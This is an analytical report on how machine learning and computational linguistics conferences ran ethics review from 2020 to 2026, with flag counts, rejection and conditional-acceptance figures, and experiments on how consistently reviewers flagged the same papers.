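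This required a much larger pool of volunteers, so the chairs recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning. They aimed for two per paper, and each volunteer had four or five papers on average. Ninety-two of the volunteers knew about discrimination, bias and fairness, which reviewers had raised as a concern in 34 papers. Only 34 volunteers covered privacy and security, a concern in 51 papers, and 13 covered legal compliance, a concern in 28. The chairs' example of a privacy and security issue was consent, so it is unclear how many of those 34 reviewers could have judged a paper on breaking into computers.

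Reviewers flagged 265 main-track papers (264 in a later passage of the same account). Of these, 202 received two ethics reviews and 48 received one, leaving about 14 with none. Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. Bengio and colleagues said, without giving a number, that some authors had improved their papers significantly.

Most of the concerns were not serious enough to prevent publication. When one was, the ethics chairs and program chairs decided the case together. They accepted eight papers on condition that the authors make changes, and later gave all eight final acceptance. They rejected one because the authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the final-version deadline, so it might have been acceptable with a few more months of work.

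The organisers at first left the Datasets and Benchmarks track out of ethics review because it had its own review process. They added it after reviewing had started. Ten of its papers then received flags, and one was rejected in part over ethical concerns.

In the main track, about 19 times as many papers received an ethics review in 2021 as in 2020, but the chairs rejected or imposed conditions on only nine papers, compared with 11 the year before. In both years this was about one submission in a thousand. Most of the extra reviews went to papers that would have failed on technical grounds or whose problems were too mild for conditions, which fits the educational aim.

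### Problems found and changes requested

Many of the common problems that Bengio and colleagues listed arose because authors had not thought enough about a sensitive subject. Some authors had built systems that generate realistic text, faces or voices without discussing how people might use them for disinformation. Others worked on face or voice recognition, which police forces and other authorities could use for surveillance. A few promoted plainly harmful applications, such as police profiling, without any criticism.

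Some authors were still using datasets that the creators had withdrawn, including Tiny Images and Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' faces. Copies remain on researchers' computers after the official version is taken down, and authors may want to use them to compare their results with older papers.

The ethics reviewers also found problems with how authors had treated people. Some had collected information about individuals without regard for privacy or consent. Others appeared to have exploited the crowdworkers who labelled their data, or had not gone to an institutional review board although their research clearly involved human subjects. Many of the remaining complaints were that papers left out information, such as where the data came from, how annotators had worked, or whether a method performed equally well for different groups of people.

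One of the listed problems was that some authors had published attacks that fool computer systems already in public use without adequately telling the operators first. Of the listed problems, this comes closest to a hazardous capability result, and responsible disclosure is a known remedy. The chairs did not mention any paper whose method was too dangerous to describe or that would have helped somebody build a weapon.

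Ethics reviewers often asked authors only to consider an issue and discuss it in the paper. Sometimes they recommended new experiments, a different dataset, limits on access to the data or code, or better documentation of a model. Adding a discussion takes little time and doesn't change the method, but replacing a dataset can mean repeating most of the experiments, and authors had only until the final version was due to make changes.

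### Confirmed cases in 2022

Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that 419 papers were flagged in the main track and 81 in the Datasets and Benchmarks track in the third year of ethics review. The ethics chairs invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed.

Reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing any of the listed concerns, so the organisers checked all 115 by hand. They found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them, almost a quarter of all the flagged papers in the track. Luccioni and colleagues did not report how many of the other flagged papers in the track had an ethical issue.

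The organisers gave fuller results for the datasets track. Of the 81 papers flagged there, 50 had no apparent issue and 31 had a confirmed one. The chairs rated two of the confirmed cases minor, 25 serious and four severe. The problems included consent, anonymity, data storage and the collection of material from websites. Ethics reviewers often asked for better datasheets, the documents that describe how a dataset was made and what it contains.

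For the four severe cases, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance and gave the area chairs their reasons in writing. The track chairs made the final decision. Luccioni and colleagues did not say what the track chairs decided, or how many of the four recommendations were for rejection, so the four cases should not be added to the rejections of earlier years.

The chairs were also reluctant to enforce rules that not every author could follow. Questions about institutional review boards came up several times in both tracks, but the organisers did not require authors to use one because some countries have far fewer boards than others. Luccioni and colleagues wanted the conference to educate researchers about harms and dual uses instead of penalising technically important work.

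Some participants did not know what ethics review could do. One question raised on OpenReview was whether ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. NeurIPS had done that in 2020, and its program chairs had stated the rule in 2021. Luccioni and colleagues did not answer the question in their account but hoped to discuss it at an open session during the conference.

### Different figures for 2022

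In its report on the following year, NeurIPS (2023) gave 474 as the number of papers flagged in 2022. This differs from the earlier total by 26, but the counts for the two tracks changed by more.

| Flagged papers | 2022, as first reported | 2022, as reported in 2023 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 419 | 362 | 395 |
| Datasets and Benchmarks track | 81 | 112 | 107 |
| Total | 500 | 474 | 502 |

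The organisers labelled the newer table "preliminary" and did not explain the changes, although one of the ethics chairs, Cherie Poland, had served in both years. The new datasets figure of 112 equals the original 81 plus the 31 confirmed cases, so somebody may have counted the confirmed cases twice. This is only a guess, and it would not explain why the main track figure fell by 57 papers.

The choice of figures affects the organisers' conclusion. They were pleased that fewer datasets papers were flagged in 2023, even though submissions to that track had more than doubled. They took this and the lower overall flag rate as signs that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. With the original count, the number of flagged datasets papers rose from 81 to 107. The rate still fell, from 18% to 11%, but the organisers had reported a much larger drop, from 25%.

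The main track's rate also fell, to 3.2%, from 4.0% on the original count or 3.5% on the newer one. A change to the review form could explain this, even if the papers were no different. In 2023, reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when they raised a flag, which probably prevented most empty flags. Without the 103 papers that had no apparent issue, the original rate for 2022 would have been 3.0%.

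The 2023 percentages for each area of concern are also too high, because they use the revised 2022 total of 362 flagged papers as the denominator instead of the 2023 total of 395. The organisers reported that the share of flagged main-track papers that reviewers had flagged for discrimination, bias and fairness nearly tripled, from 13.0% in 2022 to 33.7% in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from 122 papers, which is 33.7% of 362 but 30.9% of 395.

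The correction reduces the increase from about 2.6 times to 2.4 times. The new form has a larger effect. In 2022, reviewers named no area for 80 papers and chose "I don't know" for 38, but neither option was available in 2023. If those 118 papers had no other area ticked, discrimination came up in about 19% of the 2022 papers for which reviewers named an area, and the increase is about 1.6 times. Concerns about discrimination probably did become more common, but by much less than the organisers thought.

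### Flag counts without outcomes

For 2023, NeurIPS did not report how many of the 502 flagged papers had a real problem, how many it accepted conditionally, or whether it rejected any on ethical grounds. The organisers thanked 396 ethics reviewers for answering the call and another 76 people for volunteering on short notice.

The number of flagged papers nearly doubled in 2024. NeurIPS (2024) reported 958 in its fact sheet, or 5.48% of submissions to both tracks. Growth in submissions explains only part of the increase. At each track's 2023 rate, reviewers would have flagged about 700 papers. The flag rate probably depends heavily on the form, the instructions and the people who happen to be reviewing, which would make it a poor measure of how ethical the research is. This is more likely than a sudden drop in researchers' concern for ethics, which the 2023 organisers' reasoning would imply.

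The pool of ethics reviewers shrank slightly to 377 in the same year. If each flagged paper was meant to get two ethics reviews, as in 2021, each volunteer would have had to read just over five papers on average, and NeurIPS had asked them to read at most five. The organisers have not said whether they settled for one review per paper or left some papers without any.

The 2025 fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS does not appear to have published outcomes of ethics review for 2024, 2025 or 2026. It could still do so for 2026, since authors received their decisions only in late September and the organisers published their account of 2021 in December of that year.

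In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS said that rejected authors had received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. NeurIPS used almost the same words in its 2024 call, so the statement must refer to rejections from 2023 or earlier. It is no evidence that the program chairs have rejected a paper on ethical grounds since then.

### Papers that nobody flagged

The organisers counted only flagged papers, so their figures leave out every paper whose problem no reviewer or area chair noticed. Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for keywords related to surveillance and to the generation of faces or voices. They found papers that should have been flagged but were not. The organisers ran a similar search in 2022 for surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data generation.

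Neither account gives the number of papers the searches found. Bengio and colleagues admitted that they could not easily count the missed papers, and recommended that future organisers search systematically and early so that these papers would go to ethics review automatically. The report on 2023 does not mention a search.

A keyword search works well for withdrawn datasets, because authors have to name the data they used. It works less well for dangerous methods. It will find papers whose authors discuss how their model could help design a toxin, but it may miss papers whose authors never thought of that use or preferred not to mention it. The search also covers only subjects that someone put on the list, and the lists for 2021 and 2022 consisted of subjects that had caused trouble before.

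To estimate how many papers with ethical problems went unflagged, the organisers could have given ethics reviewers a random sample of unflagged submissions. None of their accounts describes such a sample. Even a low rate of misses would matter, because 8,857 main-track papers went unflagged in 2021. If 1% of them had a real problem, that would be about 89 papers, roughly ten times the nine that the chairs rejected or accepted with conditions. The true rate is unknown and probably differs between subjects. Only eight papers that year were flagged by more than one reviewer, which suggests that a flag depended a good deal on who read the paper.

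In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20% overall. These differences don't show that ethics review led to more rejections, because some of the flagged papers would have done badly without it. Bengio and colleagues found that some reviewers had flagged papers simply because they didn't like them, for example because the results were poorly presented. Others had used the flag to report plagiarism, which the organisers had mistakenly listed among the examples on the form.

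The eight conditional acceptances also do not show that the changes reduced any harm. The authors satisfied the chairs, but nobody has reported whether users of a restricted dataset respected the restrictions or whether readers heeded an added warning. The counts also leave out some possible benefits. Authors may drop a dubious dataset before they submit because they expect a flag. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own ethics reviews and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. If so, some projects may have changed before anybody wrote a paper about them.

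Outsiders have had little chance to check the organisers' judgement, and they have even less now that authors can keep the ethics reviews of accepted papers private. In 2021, Liu and colleagues could read all ethics reviews of accepted papers, and those of rejected papers whose authors had made them public. These came to 96 of the 452 reviews that the organisers counted, and covered 50 papers.

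## Outcomes reported by ICLR and the computational linguistics conferences

In 2021, NeurIPS sent nearly every flagged paper to ethics reviewers. At ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), somebody checks the flags first and sends only some of the papers on to ethics reviewers. This saves volunteers' time but adds a stage at which a dangerous paper can be missed. The ACL conferences have also published more about what happened after ethics review, including cases where a conference accepted papers in which its ethics reviewers had found serious problems.

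### ICLR's sorting rules in 2023

ICLR had four program chairs and a senior program chair in 2023, and they went through all 190 flagged papers themselves. They kept some papers and sent others to an ethics committee, using these rules:

| Concern | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism | Program chairs |
| Possible bias in a model or method, such as a language model | Program chairs if there is no deployment and no immediate harm, otherwise the ethics committee |
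| Human subjects | Program chairs if there are no obvious risks, otherwise the ethics committee |
| Data that the authors have no right to use | Senior program chair, general chair and ICLR's legal team |
| Offensive language in the paper | Ethics committee |
| Other concerns that are hard to settle | Ethics committee |

The rule on models leaves many papers with the program chairs, because most conference papers describe models that nobody has deployed. That is defensible for bias, since a biased model does most of its harm when somebody uses it to make decisions about people. It works less well for dangerous capabilities, because other people can use a published method years later, even if its authors never deployed anything. ICLR wrote the rule for biases, so the program chairs could have treated a hazardous method as one of the hard cases and sent it to the committee, but the rules did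 not require this.

The committee discussed at least 20 papers in detail, about one in ten of those flagged. ICLR has not published how many of the others were mistaken flags, plagiarism cases or legal questions. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and lower-scoring papers got an ethics review only if they were still under consideration for acceptance. NeurIPS had decided against this kind of shortcut in 2021.

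ICLR also tried conditional acceptance that year, for five papers. It accepted some of the remaining papers after their authors clarified matters on OpenReview and rejected the others on technical merit. ICLR therefore reported no rejections on ethical grounds, and it did not report whether the five papers met their conditions. The program chairs and senior area chairs also discussed ethical concerns about unflagged papers when they compared decisions across the conference.

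*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICLR reviewers flagged 1,100 papers in 2026. Five chairs could hardly sort that many, since each would have 220 papers instead of 38. In its retrospective on that year, ICLR (2026) gave figures for submissions, withdrawals and desk rejections but none for ethics reviews or their outcomes.

### NAACL 2021

Computational linguists began ethics review in 2020 at EMNLP, one of ACL's large conferences. The organisers brought in two ethics chairs only after ordinary reviewing, according to ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in to help their successors plan. The two chairs handled 15 papers and recorded eight as conditional acceptances and six as rejections.

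The 2021 conference of ACL's North American chapter, NAACL, prepared earlier by forming a committee of 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries, chaired by Emily Bender and Karën Fort. To protect reviewers from repercussions, the chairs never assigned a reviewer a paper from the country where that reviewer worked. The committee served only that conference. ACL set up a permanent one in October 2021, as Benotti and Blackburn (2022) noted in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*.

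NAACL reported that reviewers flagged 156 papers in three tracks, including 8% of the main track. The ethics chairs removed the spurious flags, most of which had no written justification, and assigned two ethics reviewers to each of the remaining 113 papers. Of the 30 papers that still had a good chance of acceptance, they then recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four on ethical grounds.

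The chairs of each track made the final decisions and imposed fewer conditions. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* reports seven conditional acceptances, and six of these papers got into the conference. The count may leave out the two smaller tracks, where the ethics chairs oversaw the revisions. Some of the papers recommended for rejection failed on technical grounds, but neither group of chairs reported how many the conference rejected for ethical reasons.

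Most of the conditions required authors to explain how they had treated human subjects, what their review board had approved or whether they had complied with websites' terms of service. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021), the program chairs, reproduced one of the letters in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*. It asked the authors to discuss whom the technology might harm if it failed, whether it worked equally well for different groups, and which malicious uses regulators should know about, all of which they could do by adding text.

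The program chairs concluded that a conference committee is the wrong body for such work. It has a few weeks to judge studies that are already finished, and the chairs felt they lacked the expertise for questions of copyright and terms of service. In some disputes, the ethics committee cited one clause of a website's terms and the authors cited another. The chairs preferred to leave these matters to universities' review boards and legal departments, and suggested that ACL could run a review board for authors who had none.

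The ethics chairs disagreed with part of this, arguing that a review board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, whereas a conference decides whether to publish it. The program chairs replied that these were essentially the same question. They often are when the concern is about participants. But research on a method with dangerous uses may involve no participants, and the team may not know how well the method works until the experiments are over. The ethics chairs' distinction holds in such cases, although the program chairs' complaint about time applies just as much.

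### ACL 2021

ACL's annual meeting received 3,350 submissions in 2021, and reviewers flagged 247 of them for ethics review. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) describe how the ethics chairs sorted these. Fifty had reached the chairs by mistake, with no justification or one unrelated to ethics, and authors withdrew 13 more. About 115 had common problems that did not need a detailed review. Each of these got one ethics review instead of two, and the chairs wrote it themselves if the paper was very likely to fail on technical grounds. More complex papers always had two ethics reviewers.

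The chairs prepared standard texts for the most frequent concerns, including crowdworkers' pay, privacy, copyright and dual use. For dual use, a standard text is enough if the authors only forgot to mention that people could misuse their system, but it would do little about a paper that gave real help to people seeking to misuse it. The chairs had to distinguish between these two kinds of paper on a tight schedule.

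According to *ACL-IJCNLP 2021 Program Chair Report* (Xia, Li and Navigli, 2021), the program chairs rejected any paper that failed the technical review, whatever the ethics chairs thought of it. If a paper passed, the ethics chairs could clear it, attach conditions or recommend rejection. They attached conditions to 28 papers and recommended no rejections. Authors had to explain in a separate document how they had made the required changes. The ethics chairs checked the final versions, and all 28 were accepted. Readers cannot tell which papers these were, because ACL promised authors in its *Acceptance Decision* that their conditional status would not be publicly visible.

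ACL imposed conditions on about one submission in 120, while NeurIPS intervened in about one in 1,000 the same year. A larger share of ACL submissions may have had ethical problems, because papers in computational linguistics often use people's writing and paid annotators, and ACL's ethics chairs may also have been stricter.

The ethics chairs rejected no papers, but they wrote that they would have rejected several if technical reviewers had not already done so, in some cases over methodological faults tied to the ethical problems. In the table for their successors, they put the number at two. An area chair also rejected a paper for ethical reasons during the ordinary review. The ethics chairs let this decision stand because they did not want to set a precedent that only they could reject papers on such grounds. They hoped that reviewers would come to treat an ethical problem as a flaw in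 the paper itself, like an error in a mathematical proof.

### ACL 2024, from flag to final decision

By 2024, the conference was using ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system. Authors submit a paper there, receive reviews, and can then "commit" the paper, which means sending it and its reviews to a conference for a decision. Ethics reviewers may therefore read papers that are never committed to the conference.

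Reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs selected 75 for a full ethics review, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The chairs commented briefly on about ten others. One ethics reviewer and one chair read each of the selected papers. They found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. These outcomes cover 56 papers. The other 19 were probably among the roughly 20 papers that their authors withdrew or the organisers desk-rejected.

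The ethics chairs then followed the papers to the conference:

| Result of ethics review | Papers | Committed to ACL | Rejected | Accepted to Findings | Accepted to main conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection recommended | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Major issues | 27 (26 in a later passage) | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Findings is a separate publication for sound papers that do not make the main conference.

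ACL accepted three papers in which its ethics reviewers had found major issues. It based these decisions on the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations. The ethics chairs repeated their concerns to the authors, but did not report whether the authors changed anything. The replies may have been convincing, but outsiders cannot judge this because ACL did not name the papers or describe the issues.

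Authors committed about a quarter of the papers with major issues, compared with 19 of the 24 with minor ones. Some may have held a paper back to fix problems raised in its ethics review. Others may have had poor technical reviews as well, or preferred a different conference. The ethics chairs tracked papers only as far as ACL, so nobody has reported what happened to the more than 20 uncommitted papers with major issues or a recommended rejection.

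### Advice on attacks against language models

Attacks on language models were one of three prominent subjects in ACL's ethics reviews in 2024. The others were the collection of text and its annotation, and the use of language models for tasks that may not suit them. The ethics chairs recommended that researchers who look for weaknesses in a model follow the norms of computer security:

- seek legal guidance before starting
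- disclose the intent of the research
- take care to protect data
- notify the company whose product has the weakness before publishing, and give it an opportunity to fix the problem

Authors can still publish once the company has fixed the flaw. This works well for a prompt that gets a company's chatbot to give forbidden answers, because the company can change the chatbot before the paper appears. It works less well for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix the copies on other people's computers. Like NeurIPS's disclosure rules, the advice does not cover papers that make a model better at attacking other systems.

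ACL's ethics chairs only recommended these steps, but some security conferences reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors have not shown that they addressed ethical and legal concerns, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), an interview study of ethics review at security and privacy conferences. One interviewee, who had chaired a research ethics committee at one of these conferences, supported rejecting papers over missing disclosure if the call for papers had explicitly required it. A conference could enforce such a rule fairly easily because authors can show when they contacted the company.

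### Why so many flags are mistaken

At ACL 2021, a fifth of the flags were mistakes, and Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent issue in almost a quarter of the flagged main-track papers at NeurIPS 2022. The proportion seems to have been much higher at ACL 2024. Of the 391 flagged papers, the ethics chairs ordered a full review of 75 and commented on about ten more. The remaining papers, more than 300, needed neither or dropped out.

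ACL Rolling Review attributes much of this to reviewers who fill in the form carelessly. Its ethics chairs wrote in February 2024 that "a huge majority" of flagged papers came without a justification, or with an entry such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Other reviewers flagged papers for an incomplete checklist or for lacking an ethics section, which is optional. Some had found a real problem with consent or copyright that they could have raised in their own review.

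Reviewers also flag papers because of their subject. ACL Rolling Review lists five common misconceptions: that a paper needs an ethics review whenever it concerns data, human annotators, a sensitive topic, a high-stakes field such as medicine or law, or the ethics of language technology. For example, a dataset for detecting misinformation may have dual uses, but this alone does not call for a full review. A reviewer would have better grounds to flag the paper if annotators had to read traumatic material, possibly without adequate safeguards.

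This guidance reserves full reviews for "substantial" issues, those with an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of research in the field. If ethics reviewers cannot tie a concern to ACL's code of ethics, ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* likewise ask them to consider whether the community agrees it is an issue. These limits keep reviewers from imposing their personal views or their own country's laws, but they also make it hard to object to a harmful practice that has become common. For example, if many groups already publish ways to make models better at hacking, another such paper falls within the field's norms.

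ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* are inconsistent about dangerous applications. They limit the ethics chairs to issues in "the execution of the research", yet their examples of ethical issues include failing to consider how people might use the results to cause harm. One of their sample reviews concerns a system that would reveal, or falsely claim, that people are gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way for the authors to avoid the harm and concludes that the best they can do is promise not to release the model, data and code.

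### Counts up to 2026

ACL's permanent ethics committee created the table of counts for future ethics chairs, as ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026) mention. It relies on the chairs to supply their own numbers, and several conferences are missing. These are the rows with usable figures from 2021 on:

| Conference | Flagged | Given an ethics review | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
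|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 | 83 | 55 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | no figure |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

EMNLP 2021 is left out because its row has 145 conditional acceptances but only 76 reviewed papers.

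The last two columns overstate what the conferences did. For NAACL 2021, they contain the ethics chairs' recommendations, although the program chairs reported only seven conditional acceptances. The 51 papers for ACL 2024 include those with minor issues. The table lists two rejections for EMNLP 2023, but its chairs noted that the conference ultimately rejected no papers for ethical reasons.

The ten rejections at ACL 2025 may therefore be recommendations too. If they were final decisions, they would be the most rejections any of these conferences has reported. The chairs also found no real issue in 24 papers and minor issues in 68, which leaves 16 of the 154 reviewed papers without a stated result. ACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025) lists more than 8,300 submissions, so reviewers flagged about 3% of them, compared with 7% in 2021.

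The proportion of flagged papers that got an ethics review rose from 14% at ACL 2024 to 59% at ACL 2025. Reviewers may have learned to flag more carefully, although the proportion was only 20% at EMNLP 2024, after ACL Rolling Review had published its guidance. The 2025 chairs may also have had more ethics reviewers, since ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set them a target of at least 150 active reviewers, with two for each paper where possible.

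Nedjma Ousidhoum, the ethics chair of EACL 2026, the conference of ACL's European chapter, was not sure that the two zeros were right. Ousidhoum met the program chairs only after authors had received their decisions, and learned then that no papers had been conditionally accepted. Ousidhoum added that some area chairs may still have used the ethics reviews in their decisions.

ICML does not appear to have published any outcomes of its ethics reviews. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a smaller conference on the social effects of computing, reported that reviewers and area chairs had flagged 45 of its 812 submissions, most often because a study with human subjects did not mention approval by an ethics committee (FAccT, 2025). At least one program chair read each flagged paper carefully, and authors cleared up some of the concerns in their replies.

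### Who reads flagged papers and who decides

About 94% of flagged main-track papers at NeurIPS 2021 had at least one ethics review, compared with 14% at ACL 2024. The gap in expert attention was smaller, because an ethics chair looked at nearly all of ACL's flagged papers before deciding which needed a full review. ICLR's program chairs did this sorting themselves in 2023. They can quickly judge whether a claim about a model is plausible, but they may not recognise a danger in biology or computer security. ACL's ethics chairs are mostly computational linguists and would often have the same difficulty, so under either system a hazardous paper could miss out on full review before a suitable specialist saw it.

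ICLR and ACL also saved work by concentrating on papers that were likely to be accepted. This is a sensible way to protect a conference's own proceedings, but it does less to keep dangerous work out of print, because a rejected paper can go to another conference, perhaps without having had a detailed ethics review.

None of these conferences gave its ethics reviewers the final decision. ACL 2021 came closest by making the acceptance of 28 papers conditional on the ethics chairs' approval of the final versions. In other cases, program chairs or senior area chairs could weigh an ethics review against the technical reviews and decide that the paper was good enough to accept. They may have little time to do this well. In the ACL 2025 handbook, ethics chairs were asked to deliver their recommendations at least 48 hours before authors received decisions. Program chairs could read a recommendation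 in that time, but they would struggle to find an outside expert and settle a dispute over whether a method was too dangerous to publish.

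## Experiments on flagging and on checklists

The organisers counted how many papers reviewers flagged, but these counts don't measure whether other reviewers would have flagged the same ones. NeurIPS collected evidence on this in 2021, when it gave some papers to two separate committees. In 2024, it tested whether a language model could help authors complete the checklist.

### Two committees for the same papers

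*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program chairs randomly picked 10% of the 2021 submissions and copied each one. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers, then randomly split them between the original and the copy. The two area chairs worked under different senior area chairs, so nobody handled both versions. The committees did not know about the experiment, and authors learned of it just before they received their two sets of reviews.

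The program chairs mainly wanted to measure how much luck affects acceptance. But every reviewer also had to answer yes or no to a question on whether the paper needed an ethics review, so the experiment tested flagging as well. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. The two committees flagged almost the same number of them, but mostly different papers:

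| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

Together the two committees flagged 42 papers, and both flagged three of them. When one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it too only about 13% of the time. Outside the experiment each paper had a single committee, so whether it got an ethics review depended largely on who happened to read it.

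If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), since the first committee flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 2.5% of all papers. The actual overlap was three papers, about five times that. Random flagging would produce an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. The 13% figure is still imprecise because it is based on only three shared papers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%.

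Relative to chance, flags were less consistent than acceptance decisions, which were also noisy. The committees disagreed on accepting 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%, so Beygelzimer and colleagues describe the result as a 35% improvement over chance. By the same measure, flags were only 11% better than chance. The committees disagreed on 39 flags, and random flagging would have produced about 44 disagreements. They agreed on the other 843 papers, but neither committee had flagged 840 of those.

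When only one committee flags a paper, the other may have overlooked the problem, or noticed it and thought it too minor to flag. Better training could reduce oversights, while differences of opinion need a clearer standard. The organisers tried to find out which had caused disagreements about acceptance by showing area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asking for their opinion. In 48% of the answers the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they concluded that the other committee was right. Some disagreements arose because one committee found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other did not. Beygelzimer and colleagues did not report a similar survey about flags, or what the ethics reviewers concluded about the 42 flagged papers.

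Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. Bengio and colleagues reported that, across the whole conference, 97% of the flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer, though nearly every submission had at least three reviewers. Some other reviewers may have seen no point in ticking the box after a colleague had, since one flag was enough. This cannot explain the disagreement between the two committees, because neither knew what the other had done.

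### How many papers could have drawn a flag

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a pond by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If a seventh of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a seventh of all the fish. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for the duplicated papers. The first committee flagged 23 papers, and the second flagged 22, including 3 that the first had also flagged. The first committee's 23 papers would then be 3/22 of the total, or 23 × 22 / 3, which is about 169.

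This estimate is a rough calculation from the counts published by Bengio and colleagues and by Beygelzimer and colleagues, who did not make it themselves. Taken literally, it means that about one in five of the 882 papers might have drawn a flag from some committee, and that each committee flagged roughly a seventh of these.

The estimate is very rough because it depends on three shared papers. With two it would be 253, and with four it would be 127. A standard correction for small samples lowers the original estimate to 137. Given chance alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 800.

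False positives, meaning flagged papers without an ethical problem, make the estimate too high. If a reviewer on one committee flags a paper because it is badly written, the other committee is unlikely to flag it too. The flag then adds to one committee's total but not to the overlap, which makes it look as if the committees missed more problematic papers than they did.

Differences in how easy problems are to see make the estimate too low. The method assumes that all problems are equally easy to spot, but a paper on recognising faces in surveillance footage is likely to worry both committees, while both may miss a troubling use of a general method. If the three papers that both committees flagged were the obvious cases, the committees were less thorough than the overlap suggests, and many more papers with subtle problems could have gone unflagged. Nobody has measured which of these two errors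 is larger.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that reviewers were finding real problems. Two committees can share a misconception, for example that any paper using medical data needs an ethics review, and flag the same harmless paper. And if neither committee has anyone who would recognise a dangerous result in biology, neither will flag a paper that contains one, and that paper will count as one of the 840 agreements.

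To measure how often reviewers detect problems, an experimenter needs to know in advance which papers have them. For technical errors, researchers have solved this by inserting the errors themselves. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. A similar test with ethical problems would show how many of them reviewers miss, but none of these conferences appears to have run one.

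### Disagreement among ethics reviewers

The ethics reviewers of 2021 also disagreed with each other, though less than the committees that raised the flags. Of the 202 papers with two ethics reviews, 61% had at least one ethics reviewer who ticked a box to say that there was no ethical issue. In 42% of those cases, the other ethics reviewer thought there was one. This gives the following split:

| Conclusion of the two ethics reviewers | Share of papers | Approximate number |
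|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% | 79 |
| One saw an issue and the other did not | 26% | 52 |
| Neither saw an issue | 35% | 71 |

The ethics reviewers disagreed about a quarter of the papers. They would have disagreed about half if they had ticked the box at random at the same overall rate. Their disagreement was 49% lower than chance, compared with 11% for the flags and 35% for acceptance. Their task was easier, because somebody had already picked out the paper and often named an area of concern. They also took part in the paper's discussion, where they may have influenced each other.

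These results give some idea of how much false positives could distort the capture-recapture estimate. If 35% of each committee's flags were false positives, and all three shared papers had a real issue, the committees would have found about 15 and 14 papers with real issues, and the estimate would fall from 169 to about 70.

The ethics reviewers also recorded whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. For 82% of the papers with two ethics reviewers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not, and in 43% of these cases the other found the acknowledgement adequate. Yet neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of the papers. The two figures add up to 117%, so for at least 17% of the papers, a reviewer must have reported that the authors had not acknowledged an issue that both reviewers said did not exist. Some reviewers may have ticked the box simply because the paper did not discuss ethics.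 The 82% is therefore a poor measure of how many authors ignored a real problem.

Lack of time may account for some of the disagreement. The organisers did not require ethics reviewers to read the whole paper, but these reviewers found it hard to judge how well the authors had dealt with an issue without reading all of it. Authors had used their checklists to point to relevant passages, but Bengio and colleagues found that this did not help enough.

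According to Luccioni and colleagues, technical reviewers in 2022 could not add a reason for their flag beyond the listed categories, so ethics reviewers sometimes had difficulty working out what the problem was. Technical reviewers asked for examples of when to use the flag, and some participants suggested regular office hours where both groups could ask questions.

Bengio and colleagues thought better guidance on what counts as an ethical issue might help. NeurIPS has since adopted its Code of Ethics and changed the review form. It does not appear to have published figures for any later year on agreement about flags or among ethics reviewers, so it is unclear whether the changes worked.

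### The checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

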